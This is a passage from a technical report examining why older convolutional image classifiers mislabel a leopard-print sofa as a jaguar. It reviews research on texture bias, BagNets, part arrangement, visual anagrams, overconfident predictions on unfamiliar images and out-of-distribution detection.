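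The index may be biased towards the conclusion. Its wavelet measurements record where detail lies in each region, so warping can change them a lot by moving edges a short way, even when the object remains easy to recognise. The researchers found the same fault in the older shape measures. If the index for warping is too high, networks will seem to cope well with the loss of shape. The researchers also used the untouched pictures both to fit the space and to measure the original separability. With 800 pictures and up to 512 dimensions, some of that separability is probably accidental, and almost any alteration would reduce it.

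Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability. They say that their conclusions depend on the operations, networks, photographs and wavelet features they chose, and that the index may not separate shape cleanly from texture.

These problems affect their comparison of network types less, because it tests different networks under the same operation. The five vision transformers kept more accuracy than the five convolutional networks across most of the range of blur. The two groups performed similarly under light warping, but most transformers did better under heavy warping. In the unmatched setting, the transformers kept an average of 84 percent under either operation, while the convolutional networks kept 68 percent under blur and 72 percent under warping.

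### What follows for the leopard's coat

The conflict images, the single-cue pictures and the suppression tests are compatible with the view that older convolutional networks can use contours as well as surface patterns, but usually classify by the pattern when it fills the picture and contradicts the object's shape. When the pattern stays within the object's outline, the two cues are much more evenly matched, and the result may depend on the object. The sofa error is therefore plausible for a network of that period, but the network's design did not make it inevitable.

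Researchers have not settled whether ordinary recognition depends more on texture or on local shape, because the answer changes with how they remove each cue. The sofa argument does not depend on the answer, because a leopard-print cover reproduces both the shape of the rosettes and the texture of the repeating pattern. A network that relied on either cue would detect it on the fabric as well as on the animal.

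The premise about spotted cats is probably true of these older networks, but the evidence is indirect. Shuffling images of zebras did little to hinder their classification, VGG-19 gave little weight to animal silhouettes, and people easily name a cheetah from patches of its fur. None of these experiments tested whether a network could still recognise a leopard with a plain coat.

At scales larger than a rosette, the sofa differed from a jaguar only in its overall form. Burgert and colleagues disrupted overall form in ordinary photographs by cutting each one into nine squares and shuffling them. Their basic ResNet-50 kept 83 percent of the accuracy it had on the intact photographs.

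## Whether the arrangement of parts matters to the network

ResNet-50's small loss of accuracy on the shuffled photographs doesn't establish Khurshudov's second premise, that convolution and pooling ignore the arrangement of an object's parts. People lost even less in the same test, and they can certainly tell a whole cat from a shuffled one. A head in one of the squares is often enough to name the animal, wherever that square ends up, so a classifier can score well on shuffled photographs whether or not it is sensitive to arrangement.

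Researchers have tried two better approaches. One is to build a classifier that cannot use the arrangement of parts and measure how well it classifies images. The other is to make images that can be told apart only by how their parts are arranged.

### BagNets: classifying by patch votes

Before deep networks, many of the best image classifiers counted small visual features and ignored where each one occurred, like a program that sorts documents by counting words and ignoring their order. The best of these classifiers had the right class among their five guesses for about 75 percent of ImageNet photographs. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) rebuilt this kind of classifier from a modern network and called it a BagNet.

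They started from ResNet-50. Many of its filters cover a three-by-three block of neighbouring responses, so the receptive field grows from layer to layer. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of these with one-by-one filters, which combine different responses at a single position and add nothing from the surroundings. They made three versions, in which no receptive field is more than 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The whole picture is 224 pixels wide. A BagNet then classifies a picture in four steps:

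1. It describes each small patch of the picture by 2,048 numbers.
2. It turns those numbers into one score for each of the 1,000 classes, using the same weights for every patch. These scores are the patch's votes.
3. It averages each class's votes over all the patches.
4. It applies the softmax to the 1,000 averages.

The classifier averages the evidence from all the patches, so the position of a patch has no effect on the answer, and one patch can't change how another is interpreted. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a classifier more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle, because it doesn't check for a frame or a saddle.

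BagNets, which average over small patches of the picture, were surprisingly accurate. With 17-pixel patches, the right class was among their five guesses for 80.5 percent of the test photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6 percent. Doshi and colleagues report that the first guess was right 61 percent of the time with 33-pixel patches, 55 percent with 17-pixel patches and 41 percent with 9-pixel patches, even though there are 1,000 classes and a 9-pixel patch covers only about one six-hundredth of the picture.

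Because each vote belongs to a known patch, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches counted most. For animals, eyes and legs were important, and beaks identified flamingos. The strongest evidence for a tench, a large fish, was often fingers in front of something green, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. These are parts in a loose sense, but the classifier never checks that a beak is attached to a bird.

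### A leopard and a sofa, counted in votes

An example with invented numbers shows how such a classifier could misclassify the sofa. Suppose each picture consists of 100 patches and the only two classes are "leopard" and "couch".

| Picture | Patches (invented) | Leopard vote, each | Couch vote, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 50 of spotted coat | 6 | 0 |
| Leopard | 5 of face and paws | 8 | 0 |
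| Leopard | 45 of grass | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa | 60 of spotted cover | 6 | 0 |
| Sofa | 12 of arms, legs and seams | 0 | 10 |
| Sofa | 28 of wall and floor | 0 | 0 |

The leopard's average for "leopard" is (50 × 6 + 5 × 8) ÷ 100 = 3.4, and its average for "couch" is 0. The sofa averages 60 × 6 ÷ 100 = 3.6 for "leopard", which is higher than the leopard's own score, and 12 × 10 ÷ 100 = 1.2 for "couch". The softmax gives "leopard" 92 percent on the sofa. Each sofa edge adds more to the "couch" score than a spotted patch adds to the "leopard" score, but there are only 12 edges and 60 spotted patches.

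The missing head barely lowers the sofa's "leopard" score. If the leopard's face and paws were hidden behind grass, its score would fall only from 3.4 to 3.0. The absence of a head elsewhere in the picture can't lower a patch's score for "leopard", since that score depends only on what is inside the patch.

But the error also depends on the size of the votes, which is set by training. If the training photographs had included many spotted fabrics, each spotted patch might give 6 to "leopard" and 5 to "couch". The sofa would then average 3.6 for "leopard" and (60 × 5 + 12 × 10) ÷ 100 = 4.2 for "couch". The leopard would still be classified as a leopard, by 3.4 to 2.5. A classifier that ignores position completely can therefore get both pictures right, so ignoring arrangement is not enough to produce Khurshudov's error.

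### How far ordinary networks resemble BagNets

BagNets show that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of parts, but this doesn't mean that ordinary networks ignore it. Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with ordinary networks in several ways and found that VGG-16, an older network, behaved much like a BagNet. Its class scores had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet.

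A more telling test relies on the independent contributions of patches in a BagNet. If hiding one patch lowers a score by 2 and hiding another, distant patch lowers it by 3, hiding both must lower it by 5. Brendel and Bethge blanked out squares covering about a quarter of the picture, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. For VGG-16, the two nearly matched when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper networks, the parts interacted more.

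The researchers also hid the 100 small squares that a 17-pixel BagNet ranked as most important, about an eighth of the picture. The average probability of the leading class fell to 15 percent in VGG-16, 26 percent in ResNet-50 and 37 percent in ResNet-152. When they chose the squares with established methods that examine the tested network itself, the lowest probabilities were 16, 38 and 48 percent, so the BagNet was better at identifying the squares that mattered to these networks. This shows that ordinary networks depend on the same small pieces, but not whether they also use the arrangement of those pieces, because a network that did would still depend on them.

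### Scrambling a photograph through the network's own features

Another line of evidence comes from work on generating textures. In 2015, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a picture by the responses of VGG-19 with the positions removed. For any two filters *i* and *j* in the same layer, they computed

G(i, j) = sum over all positions k of (response of i at k) × (response of j at k)

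A Gram matrix has a value for each pair of filters, calculated by multiplying the two filters' responses at each position and adding up the products. The value is large if the two filters tend to respond strongly in the same places. For example, a filter for black rings and a filter for tan fur would give a large value on a leopard's flank. Because the sum covers all positions, the value is the same wherever the rings are.

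A program makes a new texture by adjusting random noise, much as in style transfer, until its Gram matrices match those of the original. The result can be almost indistinguishable from the original if that is a picture of pebbles or fabric, but an ordinary ImageNet photograph ends up with its local pieces still recognisable and scattered over the picture.

Gatys and colleagues trained a simple classifier to name objects from the Gram matrix of the network's last pooling layer, which discards the positions of features. The right class was among its top five guesses for 87.7 percent of photographs, compared with 88.6 percent for the complete VGG-19. They argued that such a small difference is to be expected because the task is to name the object, not to locate it.

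The result is weaker evidence that the network ignores arrangement than it seems. At that depth in VGG-19, a unit's calculated receptive field is 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole picture. A single unit could therefore respond to a head above a body, and the Gram matrix would still reflect that arrangement even though it discards the position of each response. BagNets provide clearer evidence because their receptive fields are too small for a unit to respond to such an arrangement.

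Brendel and Bethge gave scrambled photographs of this kind to the complete VGG-16. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, presumably counting an answer as correct if any of five guesses was right, although many of the scrambled pictures are very hard for people to recognise. This shows that the network's final layers don't depend much on the original layout, even though they could give every position its own weight. But the pictures favour a VGG network, because the scrambling method matches averages of that network's filter responses. The method is also known not to work with ResNet and DenseNet, another deep convolutional design, so the result doesn't necessarily extend to them.

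### Which patterns go with which objects

If a network classifies an image by adding up evidence from separate patches, its answer depends on which classes it associates with each texture. In *Explorations in Texture Learning*, Hoak and McDaniel (2024) gave a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet 5,640 photographs of 47 kinds of texture, such as "bubbly" and "zigzagged", and counted how often it assigned photographs of each kind to each of the 1,000 classes.

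| Texture | Most frequent answers (share of pictures, %) |
|---|---|
| Honeycombed | honeycomb 73, chain mail 7, velvet 3 |
| Cobwebbed | spider web 66, poncho 5, radio telescope 5 |
| Striped | zebra 38, tiger 17, velvet 9 |
| Dotted | bib 25, shower curtain 15, wallet 10 |
| Polka-dotted | bib 25, Windsor tie 13, wallet 9 |
| Blotchy | velvet 16, ant 6, fig 3 |
| Scaly | honeycomb 14, tile roof 7, wool 6 |

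Stripes often produce animal labels, but dots produce labels such as bib and curtain. No spotted cat is among the three most frequent labels for any of the 47 textures. If the network labelled the sofa a jaguar because of its cover, it was probably responding to something more specific than spots, such as rosettes in the right colours. That fits the suggestion on Hacker News that the cover was a jaguar print.

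The link between dots and bibs seems to come from the training photographs. Hoak and McDaniel looked through some of ImageNet's bib photographs and easily found several with polka dots. Convolution itself gives a network no reason to associate dots with bibs rather than leopards. The shares call for some caution because the texture collection consists of real photographs, which can show objects as well as textures. The honeycombed pictures range from bathroom tiles to actual honeycombs, and some of the striped ones may well show zebras.

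Baker and colleagues suggest a related reason why networks might treat animals and artefacts differently. Sofas come in many patterns, while a leopard's coat varies little, so training may teach a network to give texture less weight for furniture than for animals. This would help the network recognise a sofa in an unfamiliar flowered print, but it would help less with a leopard-print sofa, because the print would still count just as much as evidence for "leopard".

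### Rearranged silhouettes

A silhouette has no surface pattern, so it can test whether arrangement matters without fur or fabric interfering. Ordinary networks can recognise some silhouettes. VGG-19 had the right class among its five guesses for 20 of the 40 black silhouettes that Baker and colleagues showed it. But it classified a bear whose outline consisted mostly of straight lines as "warplane", "stretcher" or "studio couch", which have straight edges like the drawing but a different overall form.

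The researchers picked six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made one set of pictures by moving the parts around while keeping most of the local contours, and another by keeping the overall form but making the outline jagged. Ten people named the objects in each set, mixed with 24 ordinary silhouettes.

| | Parts rearranged | Edges jagged |
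|---|---|---|
| People, one second | 23% correct | 92% correct |
| People, unlimited time | 37% correct | 97% correct |
| VGG-19, five guesses | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

People and the network gave opposite results. The network's answers for the jagged pictures included poodles and curly-coated retrievers. Its high score on the rearranged pictures reflects the same kind of error as the sofa. People noticed that a heap of violin pieces isn't a violin, but the network often still ranked the original labels, such as "violin", among its best guesses.

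But Baker and colleagues went too far in concluding that such networks "do not appear to represent global shape at all". They tested only six objects, chosen because the network had recognised them, and they allowed it five guesses while people wrote down one name. Rearranging the parts also cut the average probability of the right class by more than half, so the arrangement had some effect. And jagged edges both remove local evidence for a camel and add local evidence for curly fur, which could overwhelm any information the network has about the overall form.

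Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, had reached the more favourable conclusion that networks trained only to name objects in photographs become sensitive to small differences in shape and predict many human judgements of shape. The networks also responded to properties such as whether two edges are parallel or converging. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because a network can detect parallel edges within a small region without detecting how that region fits into a whole animal.

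Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, cut animal silhouettes in half along a horizontal line, flipped the bottom half from left to right and rejoined the halves. In these "Frankenstein" silhouettes, the legs face one way and the head the other, but nearly every stretch of the outline is unchanged. Baker and Elder compared them with whole and fragmented silhouettes, and concluded that people are sensitive to how the halves fit together and that the networks fail to capture this.

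Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette changes nothing, and that a black shape hides details that would make a wrong arrangement more obvious. Another problem is that a Frankenstein bear still has the head and legs of a bear. A classifier that labels it "bear" may not have detected the rearrangement, or it may have detected it when "bear" was still the best available label. As with the shuffled photographs, the task doesn't require the classifier to use any information it has about the arrangement.

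### The same tiles, two different animals

Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams to test whether classifiers use the arrangement of parts. Each anagram is a set of 16 square tiles that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. Because both images contain the same tiles, a classifier can tell the animals apart only by how the tiles are arranged.

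The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, guided by a written description. At each step, the model estimates what to remove to make the picture more like a wolf. It also rearranges the tiles, estimates what to remove to make that version more like an elephant, and rearranges this second estimate to match the original tile order. It then applies both changes. After many steps, the picture looks like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

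The test has 72 such pairs and nine animals. A network scores a point only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly, so random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81, or 1.2 percent. A classifier that ignored arrangement entirely would score zero, because it would assign both pictures the same label.

| Network | Right on ImageNet, first guess (%) | Anagram pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|
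| BagNet, 9 pixels | 41.4 | 2.8 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 55.1 | 1.4 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | not given | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0 | 77.8 |

The last three are vision transformers. ViT-B/16 learned from labelled photographs, DINOv2 learned without labels, and SigLIP learned to match pictures with written descriptions. The best networks did nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second, followed by noise, and then chose among nine icons. The scoring counts any big cat as "tiger", so a network that answered "jaguar" for a painted tiger would be marked correct.

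ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right. This score is poor, but it is three times the best BagNet's and hard to explain if arrangement has no effect on the network. Doshi and colleagues also compared the network's internal responses to different pictures. Even in the last layer, two different animals made of the same tiles produced more similar responses than two pictures of the same animal made of different tiles. The reverse was true in the later layers of EVA-CLIP, a strong transformer. Arrangement therefore has some influence on ResNet-50, but less than the pieces do.

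The test doesn't prove that the successful networks use the whole animal's shape. New shapes appear where tiles meet, and a network might recognise a face that spans two or three tiles and ignore the rest. The BagNets' low scores rule out this explanation only for features up to 33 pixels wide, and each tile is 64 pixels wide. When the researchers prevented patches in DINOv2 from exchanging information beyond a short distance, its score fell sharply, most of all when they did this in the middle layers. But the longest distance they allowed was two patches, or about 28 pixels, less than half a tile. The successful networks combine information over more than a tiny region, though perhaps not over the whole body.

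The pictures are also unusual, since all of them imitate black paint on a grey background. Doshi and colleagues reply that even networks with low scores could recognise individual pictures from the set, so the style was not the main obstacle. They repeated the test with 1,440 pairs and got almost the same ranking of networks.

### Convolution or training

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case that convolution is to blame. A convolutional filter adds up particular values at particular places. A relation such as "the same shape as" or "inside" is abstract, because it can hold whatever the objects look like and wherever they are. The paper argues that a network built from such filters has no good way to separate a relation from the objects it connects.

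Researchers further trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet, on drawings in which the correct answer depended only on a relation. In one task, the network had to decide which of two polygons had more sides. It succeeded with polygons of three to five sides but fell to chance on those with six to ten. After training to judge whether two shapes were the same, networks did little better than chance on new shapes. People learned all the relations from a few examples and easily applied them to new drawings.

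These are real failures, but the tasks demand more than recognising a leopard does. A classifier doesn't need an abstract idea of "above" to learn that a leopard's head is usually at one end of its body. It can learn the common arrangements one by one, though it will then fail on unusual poses. Baker and colleagues accept that convolutional networks can in theory become sensitive to a huge number of relations between distant places in an image.

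These networks also preserve more information about position than Khurshudov assumes, as in CaffeNet's six-by-six grid. ResNet-50 averages over positions at the end, as a BagNet does, but by then its units have large receptive fields and can respond to whole arrangements. Gatys and colleagues tried to remove information about position when generating textures, but a yellow box near the bottom left corner of one source picture reappeared near the same corner in the generated textures. They traced this to filters that respond only along the picture's border, probably because the network surrounds each picture with zeros before applying its filters.

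The anagram scores suggest that training matters more than architecture. ViT-B/16 can relate distant patches from its first layer, so it lacks the supposed handicap of convolution, but when trained on ImageNet labels it solved only five more pairs than ResNet-50. SigLIP's network of the same type and size solved 56 pairs, compared with 17 for the label-trained ViT-B/16, with about the same accuracy on ImageNet. Doshi and colleagues think that the successful training methods reward consistency between parts and wholes. DINOv2, for example, learns to give a small piece of a photograph the same description as a much larger piece. Training on repainted photographs, which greatly raises shape bias, hardly raised the anagram score.

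Design still affects the score. ViT-B/16 trained on labels scored 24 percent, while versions that also learned from labels but encoded the relative positions of patches scored between 39 and 53 percent. All the networks trained in the manner of DINOv2 or SigLIP were transformers, so the comparison can't show how much of their gain a convolutional network would achieve with the same kind of training. Finding out would require training a ResNet-50 or a ConvNeXt that way and testing it on the anagrams.

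Even so, the networks of 2015 learned little about the arrangement of parts. Training changes a network only where the change reduces errors, and using arrangement would have prevented few errors on ImageNet. A 33-pixel BagNet comes within three percentage points of VGG-16, and VGG-19's features lose less than one point when their positions are removed. Khurshudov's premise fairly describes what these networks usually did with photographs, but it is wrong about the reason, since convolution and pooling allowed them to use arrangement.

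## High confidence on images unlike the training set

Khurshudov's third premise, that the classifier must pick a class however poor the match, is true of a softmax over a fixed list of classes. But the chosen class could still have a low probability, and a user who saw "jaguar, 12 percent" would know not to trust it. So it matters how high the confidence is on unfamiliar images, and whether a program can use that confidence, or some other signal, to decline to answer.

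### How a poor match can look certain

The scores below are invented, for a classifier with only three classes.

| Picture | Leopard | Couch | School bus | Probability of "leopard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leopard | 12 | 6 | 5 | 99.7% |
| Something that fits no class | −2 | −8 | −9 | 99.7% |
| Slight preference | 2 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| The same scores doubled | 4 | 2 | 0 | 87% |
| Doubled again | 8 | 4 | 0 | 98% |

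In the first two pictures, the score for "leopard" is 6 and 7 points above the scores for the other two classes. The softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so it gives "leopard" the same probability in both pictures.

In the last three rows, doubling the scores also doubles the gaps between them. The odds of "leopard" against "couch" are e raised to the gap between their scores, so doubling that gap squares the odds, from 2.7 to 1 to 7.4 to 1. The network's confidence rises from 67 to 87 percent, although the ranking is the same and there is no new evidence.

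Ordinary training encourages this growth. The penalty for each training photograph is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class. If "leopard" is right, the first doubling cuts the penalty from 0.41 to 0.14. Therefore, once a network ranks most of its training photographs correctly, larger weights in its last layer can reduce the total penalty without improving any answers. Weight decay, a standard extra penalty on large weights, partly limits this growth.

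### A theorem about distant images

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common kind of network approaches 100 percent confidence far from its training data, in almost every direction. The theorem covers networks built from convolution, pooling and ReLUs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The proof runs as follows:

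1. For any given image, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, and pooling keeps picking the same responses, the network only multiplies the pixel values by fixed weights and adds the results. Each class score is then a linear function of the pixels.
2. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so they divide the space of possible images into finitely many regions with flat sides. These regions are convex: a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.
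3. Now multiply every pixel value by a number α and let α grow. The image moves outward along a straight line. The line can't leave a convex region and come back, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
4. In that last region, each class score equals α times a fixed slope, plus a constant. The gap between the class with the steepest slope and any other class grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the steepest class approaches 1.

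The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in the last region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. It also assumes that pixel values can grow without limit. They can't in a real picture, so Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover CaffeNet, which has extra steps that divide each response by a measure of its neighbours' strength.

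Their experiments suggest that limiting pixel values does little to prevent high confidence. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9 percent, which took a median multiplier of 8.1. They then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, and the network still had more than 95 percent confidence on 99.9 percent of the images.

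The problem was milder with unaltered photographs. The same network's average confidence was 95 percent on test photographs of its own ten classes, 80 percent on photographs of house numbers and 76 percent on photographs from a related collection with other classes. Hein and colleagues then retrained it to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise or the images near the noise that made it most confident. Its average confidence fell to 26 percent on house numbers but stayed at 76 percent on the related collection.

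The theorem can't explain why a network would label a leopard-print sofa a jaguar, because the photograph has ordinary brightness. But it does show that nothing in this design lowers confidence as images become less familiar. Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, do become less confident. Their scores shrink with distance from stored examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that their probabilities become nearly equal far from the training data.

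### Patterns evolved for a high score

Shortly before the sofa post, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that AlexNet would classify with high confidence. They used the version supplied with Caffe, the library Khurshudov used. Their program imitates evolution. It picks an image from its collection, changes it at random and runs it through the network. If the new image gets a higher probability for any of the 1,000 classes than the current best image for that class, it replaces that image.

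The program that generated the images represented them in two ways. In the first, it could change each pixel independently, which produced images like television static. In the second, it changed a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. The classifier's median confidence on the static images was only 21.59 percent after 20,000 generations, though it exceeded 99 percent for 45 classes. Its median confidence on the regular patterns was 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations.

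The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures. Most of the images were unrecognisable, but many contained something typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. Many repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. A classifier that adds up local evidence would behave the same way, as in Brendel and Bethge's example of the five loose wheels.

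Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to imitate. One explanation from Nguyen and colleagues is that similar classes compete for probability in the softmax. A pattern that raises the score for one breed of spaniel also raises the score for another, so neither gets a high probability. Rosettes might similarly raise the scores of several spotted cats at once. If a sofa scored 10 for "jaguar", 9 for "leopard" and 2 for "couch", the classifier would answer "jaguar" with only 73 percent confidence.

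The researchers also tried adding a 1,001st class for such patterns and retraining the network. New attempts to fool it reached a median confidence of only 11.7 percent. But the retrained network also put into the new class 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of formula. It had apparently learned to detect the look of the formula's output rather than the absence of a known object.

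Retraining didn't help with handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, the search still found meaningless patterns that the network labelled as digits with 99.99 percent confidence. This supports Khurshudov's complaint that a shape with none of the elements of a digit should not count as one. But the search selected images for high confidence, so it shows that such images exist and are easy to find on purpose, not how often a camera would produce one.

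### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested more realistic images. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google, classified 83 percent of the ordinary views correctly, with an average confidence of 78 percent. When the researchers moved and turned each object at random, the network classified 3.09 percent of the pictures correctly for the median object.

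That figure overstates the effect of pose. The random positions included distant ones, where the object was small, and the correct answers came mostly from nearer ones. Also, nobody measured how many of the pictures people could recognise. A second test isolates rotation better. The researchers started with pictures that the network had classified correctly and changed one angle at a time. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees was typically enough to cause an error.

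Most of these errors did not come with high confidence. Median confidence was 21 percent for wrong answers and 41 percent for right ones. Low confidence was some warning of an error, but rejecting all answers below 50 percent would also have rejected many correct ones. AlexNet made high-confidence errors more often. For the median object, it was wrong with more than 70 percent confidence on 88 percent of random poses.

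Alcorn and colleagues stress that errors carry over between networks. On pictures that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, AlexNet gave the same wrong label 10.1 percent of the time, and ResNet-50 did so 27.7 percent of the time. With 1,000 classes to choose from, that is far more agreement than chance would produce. AlexNet misclassified 99.9 percent of these pictures, but this is little evidence of shared weaknesses because it also misclassified 99.67 percent of random poses in general.

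### Unaltered photographs

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected real photographs that networks misclassify. The photographs are unaltered, so this report treats them as out-of-distribution images rather than adversarial examples, despite the paper's title. For the first collection, ImageNet-A, they downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from public websites and ran them through two ResNet-50s. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15 percent. They then limited how often the same confusion between classes could appear and chose 7,500 clear pictures by hand.

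A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17 percent of the images in ImageNet-A correctly, AlexNet 1.77 percent and VGG-16 2.63 percent. Such networks usually score at least 90 percent on ordinary photographs of the same classes. "Natural Adversarial Examples" estimates that people would get about 90 percent of ImageNet-A right.

ResNet-50 scores near zero largely because of how the photographs were selected. More interestingly, other networks fail on many of the same photographs. The collection process also gives a rough idea of how common such photographs are. The automatic filter kept 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures (11 percent), though some of those may have been unclear or wrongly labelled.

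After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that networks often relied too much on colour, texture and background. The networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and wood with nails. They classified different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel, among other things. These conclusions are the researchers' impressions, supported by maps of which image regions influenced the answer. The researchers didn't test them by changing one cue at a time.

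The second collection in "Natural Adversarial Examples", ImageNet-O, has 2,000 pictures of things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one. The paper tests whether low confidence distinguishes these pictures from ordinary ones. On its measure, guessing scores 16.67 percent and perfect separation scores 100. ResNet-50 scored 16.2 percent, and the best network tested, a vision transformer, scored 24.8.

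### Where newer models stand

Recent models no longer have low accuracy on ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6 percent for a transformer of the same name, which learned from 5.4 billion captioned images and chose among the class names without any training on ImageNet's labels. SigLIP 2, another transformer trained on captions, scored 90.5 percent in the same comparison. Both scores are at about the level estimated for people. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score between these two for its own model, which learned without labels, apart from a simple final layer trained on ImageNet.

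Newer models also do well on unusual viewpoints. ObjectNet contains photos of household objects taken from odd angles and in odd places. On the classes it shares with ImageNet, Perception Encoder's model scored 88.2 percent and SigLIP 2 scored 88.0.

Five image networks averaged 67.1 percent on the two-choice test with rotated objects. Results were more mixed for models that handle both pictures and text. Ollikka and colleagues measured 97.7 percent for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, close to the score of people with unlimited time. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5 percent. All three models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times.

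### Refusing to answer

Recognising a known object in an unusual image is a different task from noticing that the image fits none of the known classes. The simplest way to attempt the second task is to have the classifier compute a score for each image and give no answer if the score is below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the classifier accepts 95 percent of images from known classes, then count how many images from unknown classes it wrongly accepts.

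Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compared 21 ways to compute the score. Some use only the classifier's output. Softmax confidence is the oldest, and energy is an alternative designed to keep the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards:

energy score = log of the sum of exp(score) over all classes

This is about 12 for the clear leopard in the first table and about −2 for the picture that fits no class, although the softmax gives both 99.7 percent.

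Other detectors use the network's internal responses. The Mahalanobis method averages these responses for each class and measures how far a new picture's responses are from the nearest average, giving less weight to directions in which responses normally vary a lot. A nearest-neighbour method instead measures the distance to the responses for individual training pictures. If removing a cat's head barely changes the network's responses, it will barely change either distance.

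Energy sometimes works less well in practice than in principle. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) tested several detectors on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. The ranking score in this table is the chance that a detector ranks a random picture from a known class above a random picture from an unknown one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

| Detector | Ranking score, classes close to ImageNet's (%) | Ranking score, distant classes (%) | Close classes wrongly accepted (%) |
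|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78 | 82 | 74 |
| Highest class score | 75 | 74 | 86 |
| Energy | 65 | 53 | 91 |
| GEN | 83 | 90 | 59 |

GEN, which measures how the softmax probability is spread over the classes, did best of the four. Energy was close to chance on distant classes, probably because training doesn't directly constrain the overall level of the class scores, which Energy depends on. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

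Softmax confidence did especially badly on close-up photographs of textures, such as fabrics and stone. When the confidence threshold for labeling an image was set to accept 95 percent of ordinary pictures, it also accepted 96 percent of the texture photographs.

A model trained on captions can also compare a picture with words outside the list of classes, and reject the picture if those words match it better than the class names do. *ClusterMine* (2025) collects useful words from large bodies of text, and reached ranking scores of 86 and 96 percent on two sets of pictures from classes close to ImageNet's.

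The hardest current test uses ImageNet's own validation photographs. From those whose labels appeared to be wrong, Rozumnyi and colleagues selected 655 that showed an identifiable object from outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Even with the detector that worked best for it, ResNet-50 accepted 80.2 percent of these pictures as belonging to the 1,000 classes. DINOv3 had the lowest rate of any network trained on ImageNet's labels, at 64.4 percent. No combination of network and detector they tried got below 51 percent, even with models trained on captions. People had approved the original labels, so these pictures are difficult for people too.

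Suppose that 950 of 1,000 pictures belong to known classes and 50 are as difficult as these. At a miss rate of 64.4 percent, the program would catch about 18 of the 50. It would also reject about 47 pictures that it should have classified.

Some published gains are also smaller than they seem. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, studied detectors trained on examples of unfamiliar pictures. Researchers usually test these detectors on other pictures from the same collection, so a detector can succeed by learning what that collection looks like. On ImageNet, a simple detector trained on internal responses achieved a ranking score of 98.9 percent when tested this way, but 91.7 percent on a collection it had not seen. A scoring formula that was not trained on any unfamiliar pictures achieved 89.1 percent. Most of the apparent gain came from recognising the collection, much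 as the retrained AlexNet had learned to recognise images produced by a formula.

### The sofa belonged to a known class

Even a perfect detector of unknown classes would not have stopped the network from labeling the leopard-print sofa "jaguar". "Studio couch" was one of the network's classes, so the detector would have accepted the picture.

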